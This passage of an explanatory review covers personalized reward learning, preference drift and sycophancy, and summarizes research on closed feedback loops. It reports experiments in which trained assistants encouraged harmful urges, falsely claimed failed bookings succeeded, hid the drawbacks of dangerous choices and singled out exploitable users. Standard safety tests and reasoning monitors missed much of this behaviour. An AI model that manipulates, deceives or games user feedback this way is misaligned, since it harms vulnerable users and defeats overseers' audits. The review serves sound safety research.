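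Uplifting is the closest of the four styles to flattery, and T-POP learned it easily. GPT-4o judged T-POP's answers more uplifting than the unsteered model's about 96% of the time. It is unknown whether the answers were also less accurate. Some questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but the main comparisons scored only style.

Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated choices at random. Reversing 30% of them lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as evidence of robustness. With 90% reversed, the system should have learned the opposite taste, but it still scored 0.493, above the 0.451 of an untrained reward model. Some of T-POP's gain therefore probably comes from something other than the user's choices.

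T-POP selects each answer by its current score, without planning how that answer might change the user's later choices. If the answers did change the user's taste, the reward could still follow that change. The experiments could not show this because GPT-4o's instruction stayed the same throughout.

### Learning from what users write next

Few users will compare two answers every time they ask something, but users do write follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that uses these messages, called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The paper also studies WildChat, a public log of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the user retried a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

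In one version of RLHI, the model rewrites its earlier answer using the user's follow-up, and the rewrite counts as preferred to the original. In the other version, for requests without a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. Both versions use a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. A language model writes the persona from that user's past messages. The reward model takes the persona as input when scoring, and so does the assistant during DPO training.

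The messages came from real people, but Jin and colleagues pooled them to train one model for everyone. The rewrites used 1,268 users' conversations. OpenAI's o3 model, imitating each user, rated the rewrite-trained model's answers better than ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the starting model. Ten human participants, also judging on behalf of the logged users, preferred the two trained versions to the starting model in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

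If a user's follow-up message objects to a correct answer, a rewrite that gives in becomes the preferred one unless a filter removes the pair. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored below the original under the persona-based reward and applied further quality checks. Without filtering, the gain in their user-based evaluation shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, so most of it depended on a standard other than the user's reaction. They did not report how often the filter removed a rewrite that gave in to a mistaken user. They also trained on mathematics conversations, but the simulated users there pointed out only errors that human annotators had already marked.

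Jin and colleagues worked from a fixed log, so the loop was open. They also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the log with answers from Llama, Meta's open model, so the users' follow-up messages were reactions to different text from the answers now in the log. In their conclusion, they propose letting a deployed model learn continually from its own users, and they expect major gains from this. In such a system, one user's reactions would have little effect on the shared weights, but that user's persona would still depend only on their own messages.

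*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a framework for personal agents that learn while in use. It turns the user's repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback into training signals for reinforcement learning. Some signals show how well the agent did, and others show in more detail what it should have done. The updates run while the agent keeps working.

### When preferences change

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) close the loop without training any weights. Their agent keeps short written notes about each user. Before acting, it looks up the relevant notes and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains something worth remembering and, if so, adds or rewrites a note.

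They tested the agent on 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. Partway through, they replaced every user's preferences, in the household tasks with opposite ones. The agents had a chance to adapt and then took a final test without feedback:

| What the agent could use | Household tasks, correct | Shopping, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Answers to its questions | 35.7% | 56.0% |
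| Corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes seemed to settle every request, so it stopped asking.

Suppose a user's preferences switch at most K times over T rounds, where K is at least 1, and no request looks ambiguous to the agent. Liang and colleagues prove that if an agent never uses feedback after acting, its number of errors grows in proportion to T, while an agent that updates after its first error following each switch makes at most K errors.

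The proof needs only one switch. Action 0 is right before round τ and action 1 is right from then on, and τ is equally likely to be any round. The agent gets no sign of the switch, so its actions cannot depend on τ. At round t, action 0 is wrong with probability t/T and action 1 with probability (T − t)/T. Even if the agent always takes the safer action, its expected number of errors is

(1/T) Σ min(t, T − t) ≈ T/4

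Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 250 errors, compared with at most one for an agent that takes the correction.

In the proof, τ is drawn at random, independently of the agent's actions, so the agent has no influence on the change. Without that assumption, the result can fail. For example, a user might dislike coffee but come to like it after 20 servings. An agent that brings coffee every time and ignores all complaints makes about 20 errors, however many rounds follow. This agent would score well on the paper's measure, which counts an error when the agent's action doesn't match what the user wants at that moment.

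The guarantee for the agent that updates holds no matter who caused the switch. Suppose months of agreeable answers have made a user less willing to hear objections. When the assistant next raises one, the user complains, the assistant notes that they prefer support, and by the paper's measure it is correct from then on. It would make the same update if the user had changed for their own reasons, but here the update reinforces a change the assistant caused, because the user now hears even fewer objections.

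Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, prove a similar result for reward models. If a fraction f of users reverse their preferences at round T₀, a reward model fixed at that point loses at least f × (T − T₀) × Δ in expected reward by round T. Here Δ is the average gap, for those users, between the answer they now like best and their old favourite. In the experiments, a small reward model chose which of 21 language models' answers to show each user and learned from the rating of the chosen answer. The ratings came from real people in PRISM, but the researchers imposed the reversals. With moderate drift, models that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random. PEARL scored 4 points higher than an updating model that always showed the answer it currently rated highest.

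PEARL tries uncertain answers more often when a rating differs from its prediction by more than is usual for that user. This works well when the user's preferences reverse suddenly. A gradual shift toward what the system already supplies might never trigger it, because the user's ratings would become easier to predict.

### Which designs close the loop

A frozen reward can't follow changes in the user's preferences, whether or not the assistant caused them. Suppose a new user asks for short answers and frank criticism, and the developer fits a reward to that request and freezes it. On a bad day, when the user would rather have praise, the assistant still criticizes. If the developer instead refits the reward after every conversation, the bad day counts as evidence about what the user wants, and the softer answers that follow shape the next round of evidence. Once every answer on offer agrees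 with the user, their choices can't show that they would have valued a challenge. T-POP's bonus for uncertain tokens partly counteracts this.

A loop can also close without a reward model. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes personalization through memory as a continuous feedback loop: each interaction updates a model of the user, which then steers the agent's next action. The table counts such designs as closed. It classifies each system by how it is built, even if its tests could not reveal influence on users. The tests of T-POP, PEARL and the note-taking agent could not, because they used simulated tastes or recorded ratings, which the answers could not change.

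| Design | Whose feedback | Keeps updating? | Strength of optimization | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 RLHF | Hired raters | No | Strong: full reinforcement learning | No |
| Personal reward fitted once from stated preferences | The user, at the start | No | Weak to moderate: best-of-N or guided generation | No |
| Li and colleagues' user embedding | The user's stored choices | No | Moderate: a few trained weights per user | No |
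| Jin and colleagues, RLHI | Many users' logged messages, pooled | No, only proposed | Strong: DPO on the whole model | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Profiles and records of behaviour | No | Strong: full reinforcement learning | No |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, PEARL | The user's rating of each answer shown | Yes | Weak: picks among 21 answers | **Yes** |
| Liang and colleagues | The user's replies and corrections | Yes | Weak: notes in the prompt | **Yes**, through memory |
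| Qu and colleagues, T-POP | The user's choice between two answers | Yes, until frozen | Moderate: guided generation | **Yes**, until frozen |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | The user's follow-up messages | Yes | Strong: reinforcement learning during use | **Yes** |

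## Formal models of a system that can change its own judge

In a mathematical model, an assistant's answers can change the person who scores them, which cannot happen in tests with simulated tastes or recorded ratings. Such a model can show when changing that person would raise the assistant's score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The ordinary version has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has a family of reward functions:

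(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of states of the outside world, such as the conversation so far, and A is the set of actions, here the possible answers. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge an answer. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state. Since θ′ depends on a, an answer can change the person who judges it. In a product with per-user reward models, R_θ is roughly the model the developer would get by fitting a new one while the user is in state θ.

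In a two-turn example, an assistant either challenges or validates a user's view in each turn. The user always scores a challenge at 0.7, and being challenged does not change how they score later responses. They score validation at 0.6 at first, but being validated raises that score to 1.0.

### Whose scores should count

The instruction "maximize the total score" is incomplete until someone specifies which version of the user does the scoring. If the user scores each turn at the time, validating twice wins 1.6 to 1.4. If the user's initial preferences determine both scores, validating twice loses 1.2 to 1.4. If the final preferences determine both scores, the first validation also counts as 1.0, and validating twice wins 2.0 to 1.4.

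These choices loosely match ways of building a product. A personal reward fitted once and then frozen uses the user's initial preferences. One that follows the user's reactions uses current preferences, and a rating of the whole conversation, given when it ends, uses final preferences.

Judging a system by a user's initial preferences has risks, even though it looks like the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developer fits a personal reward model to a user, Charlie, and then trains the chatbot with it. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer fitted the model, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the model later may not help, because by then Charlie may ask for more of the same. Initial preferences can also justify changing somebody. In another example, Derek wants above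 all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The plan that scores best by his initial ambition is to make him a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the two-turn example and to a reversed version of it. In the reversed version, validation scores 0.7 and changes nothing, while a challenge scores 0.6 at first and 1.0 once the user has learned how useful challenges are. In both cases, the inaction baseline is the answer that leaves the user unchanged.

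| What the assistant maximizes | If validation changes the user | If challenge changes the user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by current preferences, over both turns | Validate | Challenge |
| Scores by final preferences | Validate | Challenge |
| Scores by initial preferences | Challenge | Validate |
| Scores by the preferences the user would have had under inaction | Challenge | Validate |
| Current scores, using only plans that don't influence the user | Challenge | Validate |
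| Current scores, one turn at a time | Challenge | Validate |
| Scores by one cognitive state that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| Plans that no version of the user ranks below inaction | Challenge | Validate |

Someone who thinks this user benefits from being challenged would want "Challenge" in both columns. No row has that unless the developer decides in advance which version of the user to believe. The objectives that protect the user from flattery also prevent the user from learning to value criticism.

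The paper reaches a similar conclusion from five small examples of its own. Each objective either permits influence that people would probably object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable plan. Toy examples can show that an objective can fail, but not how often a real assistant would meet such a case.

### Planned influence

To tell whether an assistant influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare the path of the user's cognitive states under the assistant's policy with the path if the assistant does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the two paths differ.

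In the two-turn example, scoring by current preferences creates such an incentive. The first validation scores 0.1 less than a challenge, and each later one scores 0.3 more, so over T turns validation's total is higher by 0.3(T − 1) − 0.1. The initial loss can be much larger. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a user rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, then becomes a believer and rates later ones at +100, so the total score for showing them becomes positive on the third turn.

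They also prove a more general result for finite problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back from the changed state. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average available without it, influence is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon. The reward lost up front affects only how long that horizon must be.

All of this assumes that one can add up scores given by different versions of a person, which can produce odd results. In another example from the same paper, a user initially gives inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced gives them 25 and 20. Both versions of the user prefer inaction, but the system influences the user on every turn except the last, because the changed user gives both actions higher scores.

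When a per-user reward model is fitted only to choices, an arbitrary convention for the zero point could create or remove the incentive to plan, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only differences between scores. The user in the two-turn example initially scores a challenge 0.1 above validation, and later 0.3 below it. Suppose the developer refits the reward after the change and has to set its zero point each time. With a challenge set to zero, validating twice beats challenging twice by 0.2. With validation set to zero, it loses by 0.2, and with the two scores centred on zero, the plans tie. Star ratings and thumbs-up rates do have an absolute level, so an assistant trained on them can gain by making its user easier to please.

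### Drift that nobody planned

An assistant that optimizes one turn at a time picks the challenge, which scores 0.7 against 0.6 for the alternative, and the user never changes. This supports the common reply that training on single answers can't reward an assistant for accepting a lower score now to change the user.

If the first validation score is 0.75 instead of 0.6, the same short-sighted assistant validates, because 0.75 is higher than 0.7. The user changes, and from then on validation scores 1.0 while the alternative scores 0.7. The assistant never had to accept a lower score now to get a higher one later.

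In this version the user's initial preferences also favour validation, 1.5 to 1.4, so a frozen reward would have led to the same choices. If the assistant later has an unusually good challenge, worth 0.8, it beats validation at 0.75 under the frozen reward. Under the updated reward it loses to validation at 1.0, so a slight initial preference has become hard to overturn.

Even with the original numbers, drift can start by accident. If validation scores 0.6 and the assistant validates in 5% of turns through random sampling, it has a 64% chance of validating at least once in 20 turns. In the example, a single validation is enough to start the drift. Real people presumably change more slowly, and many would change back.

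Planned influence therefore requires optimization across turns, so that a later gain can offset an earlier loss. Drift can happen without planning, as long as answers affect the user's tastes and the reward keeps following those tastes. Williams and colleagues found that models can learn to manipulate simulated users, but drift could still occur in a system without that ability.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which neither side looks ahead. In each round, a model produces K candidates and users pick one. With two candidates, the picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer retrains the model on the picks, and the users' taste, a vector w, moves toward the average features of the new model's output:

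w_new = (1 − ρ) w_old + ρ × (average features)

Here ρ is the speed at which exposure changes taste. One vector represents all users, so the setting is closer to pooled user feedback than to a per-user reward, but the equations would be the same for one person with one assistant. There is no separate reward model.

In an invented run, 55% of the initial answers validate the user and 45% challenge them, and users start out indifferent between the two. Users pick from pairs of answers, their taste moves halfway toward the output each round, and a one-point difference in score multiplies the odds of a pick by about 150. The share of validating answers rises to 58% after two rounds, 75% after four and 97% after six. If it starts at 45% instead, it falls to 3%. The model amplifies whichever kind of answer has an early lead, with no built-in preference for flattery. An assistant that starts out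 agreeable, as current ones do to some extent, would become more so, but a blunt one might become blunter.

Wei and colleagues prove that every possible output can become a resting point, at which the model produces nothing else and users' taste matches it. They also prove that a system will converge to such a point if it starts close enough and no other output shares that output's features. Mixing in enough data from outside the loop leads the system to the same long-run outcome wherever it starts. The proof relies on a bound for how much the curation step can magnify a difference between two models. That bound is about 139 even when a one-point difference multiplies the odds by only 2.7, which describes much less decisive users than those in the invented run. A guarantee based on this bound would require users' picks to make up less than 1% of the training data, though less outside data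 may well suffice in practice.

### How far single-answer training helps

Training on single answers removes the planned influence in the two-turn example, as long as each answer's label measures only that answer. But developers may prefer labels that cover a longer period, such as whether the user was satisfied at the end of the conversation or came back the following week. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos one at a time by their predicted effect on the length of the whole session.

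In the example, such a label is the total score over both turns. Suppose the assistant answers at random at first. A validation in the first turn scores 0.6, and the next answer scores 0.85 on average, for a total of 1.45. A challenge scores 0.7, and the next answer scores 0.65 on average, for a total of 1.35. An assistant that picks the answer with the higher predicted label will therefore validate in the first turn. As the developer collects new conversations and retrains, the predictions approach 1.6 and 1.4, the totals a planner would calculate.

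This process repeats the two steps of a standard reinforcement learning method, estimating the long-run value of each action and then choosing the best one. Carroll and colleagues show that it converges to the far-sighted optimum if the estimates are accurate. But accurate estimates are hard to get, and users and content change while the process runs, so a real system may fall well short of that optimum.

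*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes the same point about recommender systems. It calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. A team might switch from rating answers to rating conversations for good reasons, without realizing that the new ratings reward the assistant for influencing the user.

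Short horizons can also make things worse. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will favor clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Flattery could work the same way if users eventually notice that the advice was bad and leave. If they never notice, a longer horizon gives the system more time to benefit from having changed their judgment.

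### When training increases agreement

The examples so far assigned the scores by hand. Shapira and colleagues work out what a learned reward has to look like for training to increase sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and let the rest correct the mistake. With β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as before, the ideal trained policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

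p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over corrections. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When training is weak, this comes down to which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

Under strong training, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the remaining 10%, the most charming ones, score 3.0. Agreeing answers then average 0.75, less than corrections. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, weak training with β = 10 lowers that share slightly, to 19.7%. Stronger training raises it, to 24% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 0.5. A developer who compared average scores, or tested only a lightly trained version, would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

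Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models, which learn from pooled data or other general sources rather than from one user. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

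The gap comes from raters' comparisons of agreeing answers with corrections. B is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there are unlimited data, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when B is positive. A few pairs in which the correction wins overwhelmingly can outweigh many in which the agreeing answer wins narrowly.

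### The condition with one person's data

With a per-user reward model, B describes only that person. Suppose nine users in ten choose the agreeing answer 20% of the time and the tenth chooses it 90% of the time. Pooled, agreement wins 27% of comparisons, so B is about −1.0. Fitted separately, B is −1.4 for each of the nine and +2.2 for the tenth. Assume that all agreeing answers score alike, that all corrections do too, and that the starting model agrees 20% of the time. With β = 1, training gives these results:

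| Reward | Agreement with each of the nine | Agreement with the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| A model for each user | 5.9% | 69% | 12% |

Personalization makes the assistant slightly more honest with most of these users. Average honesty still falls, because nearly all of the increase in dishonesty affects the one user who is least likely to complain.

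The example keeps everyone's preferences fixed and changes only how they are pooled. Replacing outside raters with users may also change the preferences in the data. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. A rater who shares the prompt's misconception will think the agreeing answer is accurate and may choose it without wanting flattery. Under a per-user reward, the user who states a false belief always judges the correction. The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it, and some users will recognise a good correction. The paper's proofs also assume far more comparisons than any single user supplies.

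The condition applies at one moment, and a closed loop can change whether it holds. In the original two-turn example, validation initially scores 0.1 below a challenge, so training on the initial reward reduces agreement, and an audit of the reward on the first day would find nothing wrong. After one validation, it scores 0.3 above a challenge, so training on the refitted reward increases agreement.

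### Telling learning from manipulation

Not every change in the user is a harm. People change their preferences whenever they learn something, and an assistant that never affected anyone's views would be useless as a teacher. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences are partly made through interaction. People come to value what they have chosen, especially when their initial preference was weak, and the wording of a question can affect the preference they report. Schools and public health campaigns change preferences deliberately, and most people approve.

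Carroll and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe a second user, Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired, but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. In the model, her case is mathematically identical to that of the user who becomes a conspiracy theorist. Many people would approve of the AI's influence on Diana and condemn its influence on the other user, so no formula that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can match both judgments.

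A model would need more information, starting with a baseline for how the person would have changed without the assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows why. It had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, and compared two kinds of personalization with a non-personalized version. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization. Without the non-personalized version for comparison, researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalization. The design still can't show how people would have changed with no assistant, and it did not use per-user reward models.

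The model would also have to separate beliefs from preferences. A user may score validation higher because the assistant checked their figures and found them correct, or because they have lost the habit of hearing objections. Their choices could look the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring answers by what the person would think of them if their beliefs were correct, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate beliefs from preferences in practice. Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs are correct.

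Finally, it matters how the change came about and whether the person endorses it. Kanwal and Tran propose that acceptable influence should be coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected against manipulation, and should leave people more capable. These criteria are sensible but hard to turn into a reward. The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' framework score answers, and can't directly express a preference about how one's preferences should change. Asking the user afterwards is not enough. In one of their examples, Alice asks for help eating healthily, and her assistant soothes her worries about food until she is happy with her old diet. She would endorse the result afterwards, but might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

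### How far ahead the user must look

Users might be able to prevent some of this by refusing to reward answers that they enjoy but don't value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight that takes. In his model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with what the system offers, and an impulsive side decides for how long. The system maximizes engagement, so it favours tempting content over content the user values more. The user's interests stay fixed during a session, but their behaviour misrepresents those interests.

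Suppose a validating conversation is worth 0.6 to the user and a challenging one 0.7, but the validating one lasts twice as long. Refusing validation costs the user 0.6 now and brings the better conversation from the next interaction onward. It pays only if the user's effective horizon, roughly the number of interactions they take into account, exceeds

r_challenge / (r_challenge − r_validation) = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7

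A user who looks fewer than seven interactions ahead will accept the validation, and the system will keep supplying it. If validation were worth only 0.35, looking two interactions ahead would be enough for the user to reject it. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting answer is nearly as good as the better one, so each mistake does little harm.

A signal with a small cost, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the required horizon. When the cost is 0.1, the horizon falls from seven to five. The user can then tell the system what they want without giving up the whole conversation.

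These thresholds apply when people with other interests dominate the system's expectations, so that the user has to stand out from them. A per-user reward model can have the same problem even though its data includes no other people, because Shirali defines a user type by what somebody wants in a particular session, and one person can be several types. Someone who wants reassurance on most evenings and hard criticism before a big decision would have to stand out from their own history to get the criticism.

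## Training experiments with simulated users

An incentive to deceive users matters only if the model gives deceptive answers during training. A safety-trained assistant almost never encourages anyone to take heroin, so training might never reward it for doing so, even if some users would approve. Williams and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from 2024, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. They pooled the feedback to train one shared model and did not fit a reward to any single person.

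### How the training worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across 28 sub-settings in four broad settings. In each round, the assistant responded to a fresh sample of them, and a second language model rated the responses from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. This second model was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three of the settings. The fourth used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because Llama's reactions there were not realistic enough.

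Real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, and language models were very bad at imitating this. Williams and colleagues therefore ranked the conversations by rating, labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. Each rating was an average of the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the rating model gave to each, so it probably varied much less than a real person's feedback would.

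The assistant was then trained on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas the related method DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. The updated assistant produced the conversations for the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The simulated user's rating served directly as the reward, without a trained reward model.

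### What the assistant learned in each setting

In the first experiments, every simulated user was open to exploitation. The table gives the average rating from these users before and after training.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
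| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | An undecided user asks whether to do something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | A user's wording gives away their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These ratings measure the users' satisfaction. Harmful behaviour, judged mostly by GPT-4o-mini, also rose in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The starting model had almost always behaved well, except that it gave some bad advice to undecided users and often agreed with users' political views. After training, when a chef who had once overdosed asked about taking a little heroin before a critic's visit, the assistant called it a great idea.

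The therapy and politics settings are closest to ordinary sycophancy. Falsely saying a booking succeeded can deceive even users who dislike flattery, because no user can see the failed tool call. An outside rater would catch the lie only if the developer showed them the error message.

The advice setting comes closest to an influence incentive. If the user went ahead with the harmful action, the simulation gave them a good experience, which tended to raise their rating of the assistant's next message, so the assistant learned to make the action more likely. This changed what a user did and felt within one short conversation, which is much less than changing their tastes. Williams and colleagues therefore call their results "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the person. No simulated user came back for a second conversation, so the experiments could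 not show the slow drift in the formal models.

Some of these habits spread to settings where the assistant had not been trained. The model trained only on therapy conversations scored 9.56 with the political users, almost as much as the model trained on politics. The model trained on advice scored 7.68 in the booking setting, where it consistently lied about bookings. Training on bookings, however, hardly changed the ratings for therapy or politics. If personal rewards have similar effects, someone who rewards reassurance about their drinking might also start to hear more agreement about politics.

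The results seem to hold for more than one model and training method. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, in which the model is just trained to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### When only one user in fifty is exploitable

Many people who are struggling with alcohol would presumably rate an assistant higher for helping them stop. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users, whom they called exploitable, rewarded validation, while the rest rewarded appropriate advice. The opening of each conversation included memory notes that described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained assistant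 encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

In one example, the researchers wrote two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both versions sent the same message and differed only in the character traits in the notes. The assistant offered to help Mateo explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to yell more often when they described him as believing that the chatbot was infallible.

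The ratings show why sorting users in this way increases reward. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of users are exploitable.

| Assistant | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with exploitable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

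An assistant that validates everyone would get very low ratings in this population. One that treats the two groups differently gets higher ratings from both than the untrained model does. Only 0.04 of its total gain of 0.39 points comes from the exploitable users, so a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice what had happened to them.

The other 98% of users don't protect the exploitable ones. Averaging across users stops helping once the assistant can tell who will score its answer, as in the invented example of the gushing answer, and here it could tell from the memory notes.

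The assistant may have exploited these users less fully than when it was trained with exploitable users alone. Their average rating rose only about halfway from 4.30 to 8.61. But in an online summary of the study, Williams and colleagues report that the amount of harmful behaviour toward these users hardly varied with their share of the population. Both could be true if the assistant encouraged harm about as often but pleased the users less when it did.

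### How much the assistant has to know

Suppose the assistant isn't sure which kind of user it is talking to. Going by the table, switching from the untrained model's answers to validation gains 4.31 points with an exploitable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. Validation raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is exploitable is above

5.37 / (4.31 + 5.37) ≈ 0.55

If 2% of users are exploitable, a clue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. The memory notes easily met this standard because Claude had written them from different instructions for the two groups. Real clues are rarely so clear, but weaker ones can be combined. Six independent clues, each only twice as common among exploitable users, would be enough, since 2⁶ is 64, and an assistant that remembers months of conversation might well have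 that many.

Williams and colleagues also tested other clues, in populations where half the users were exploitable. In one version, the only difference between the groups was whether the notes suggested that the user liked red or blue, and the assistant learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly. The assistant struggled to distinguish users after one message, but did better after a second.

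In the hardest version of the experiment, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant could distinguish exploitable users from others only by how they replied. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. When the assistant has little evidence of which kind of user it is talking to, it also validates some people who would have preferred good advice.

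These versions show that a clue can be unrelated to gullibility. When half the users are exploitable, a clue only 1.25 times as common among exploitable users as among the others is enough to make validation worthwhile, but these versions don't show that such a faint clue would be enough when exploitable users are rare.

Williams and colleagues argue in their summary that the number of exploitable conversations probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. By this argument, a large product could have enough examples even if very few of its users were exploitable. That seems right when the clue is clear, but when it is ambiguous, the share matters too, as they acknowledge in the appendix.

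### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through three public safety tests, which a developer might expect to catch an assistant that recommends heroin. The first measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how far its comments on an argument, poem or maths solution shift when the user says, for instance, that they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

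| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Therapy, all exploitable, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

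The tests detected some of the harmful behavior. Two scores worsened, rising by half, for the therapy model trained only with exploitable users. But the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored slightly better than the untrained one on every test. The advice model did too, even though it had learned to hide the drawbacks of dangerous choices.

The likely reason is that the test prompts contain nothing to suggest an exploitable user. Replying to a comment on the online summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding the character traits to the prompts would make the answers much more sycophantic or toxic, and planned to check. An audit of a personalized assistant would also miss such behavior if it left out the users' profiles, because it would examine only how the assistant treats a stranger.

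An experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that a monitor looking for stated bad intentions in the assistant's reasoning would miss many cases. They asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, according to the notes on the user, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, but the model wrote that the doctors were wrong and that he should take it. Occasionally it wrote openly that it meant to exploit the user's weaknesses. These passages are weak evidence about what the model was doing, because the prompt pressed it very hard to explain its motives and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

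### Two remedies that helped only in part

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour from public datasets to every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This reduced harm a little in some settings but not in therapy. Yet the therapy model trained this way scored far better than the untrained model on all three tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy worked.

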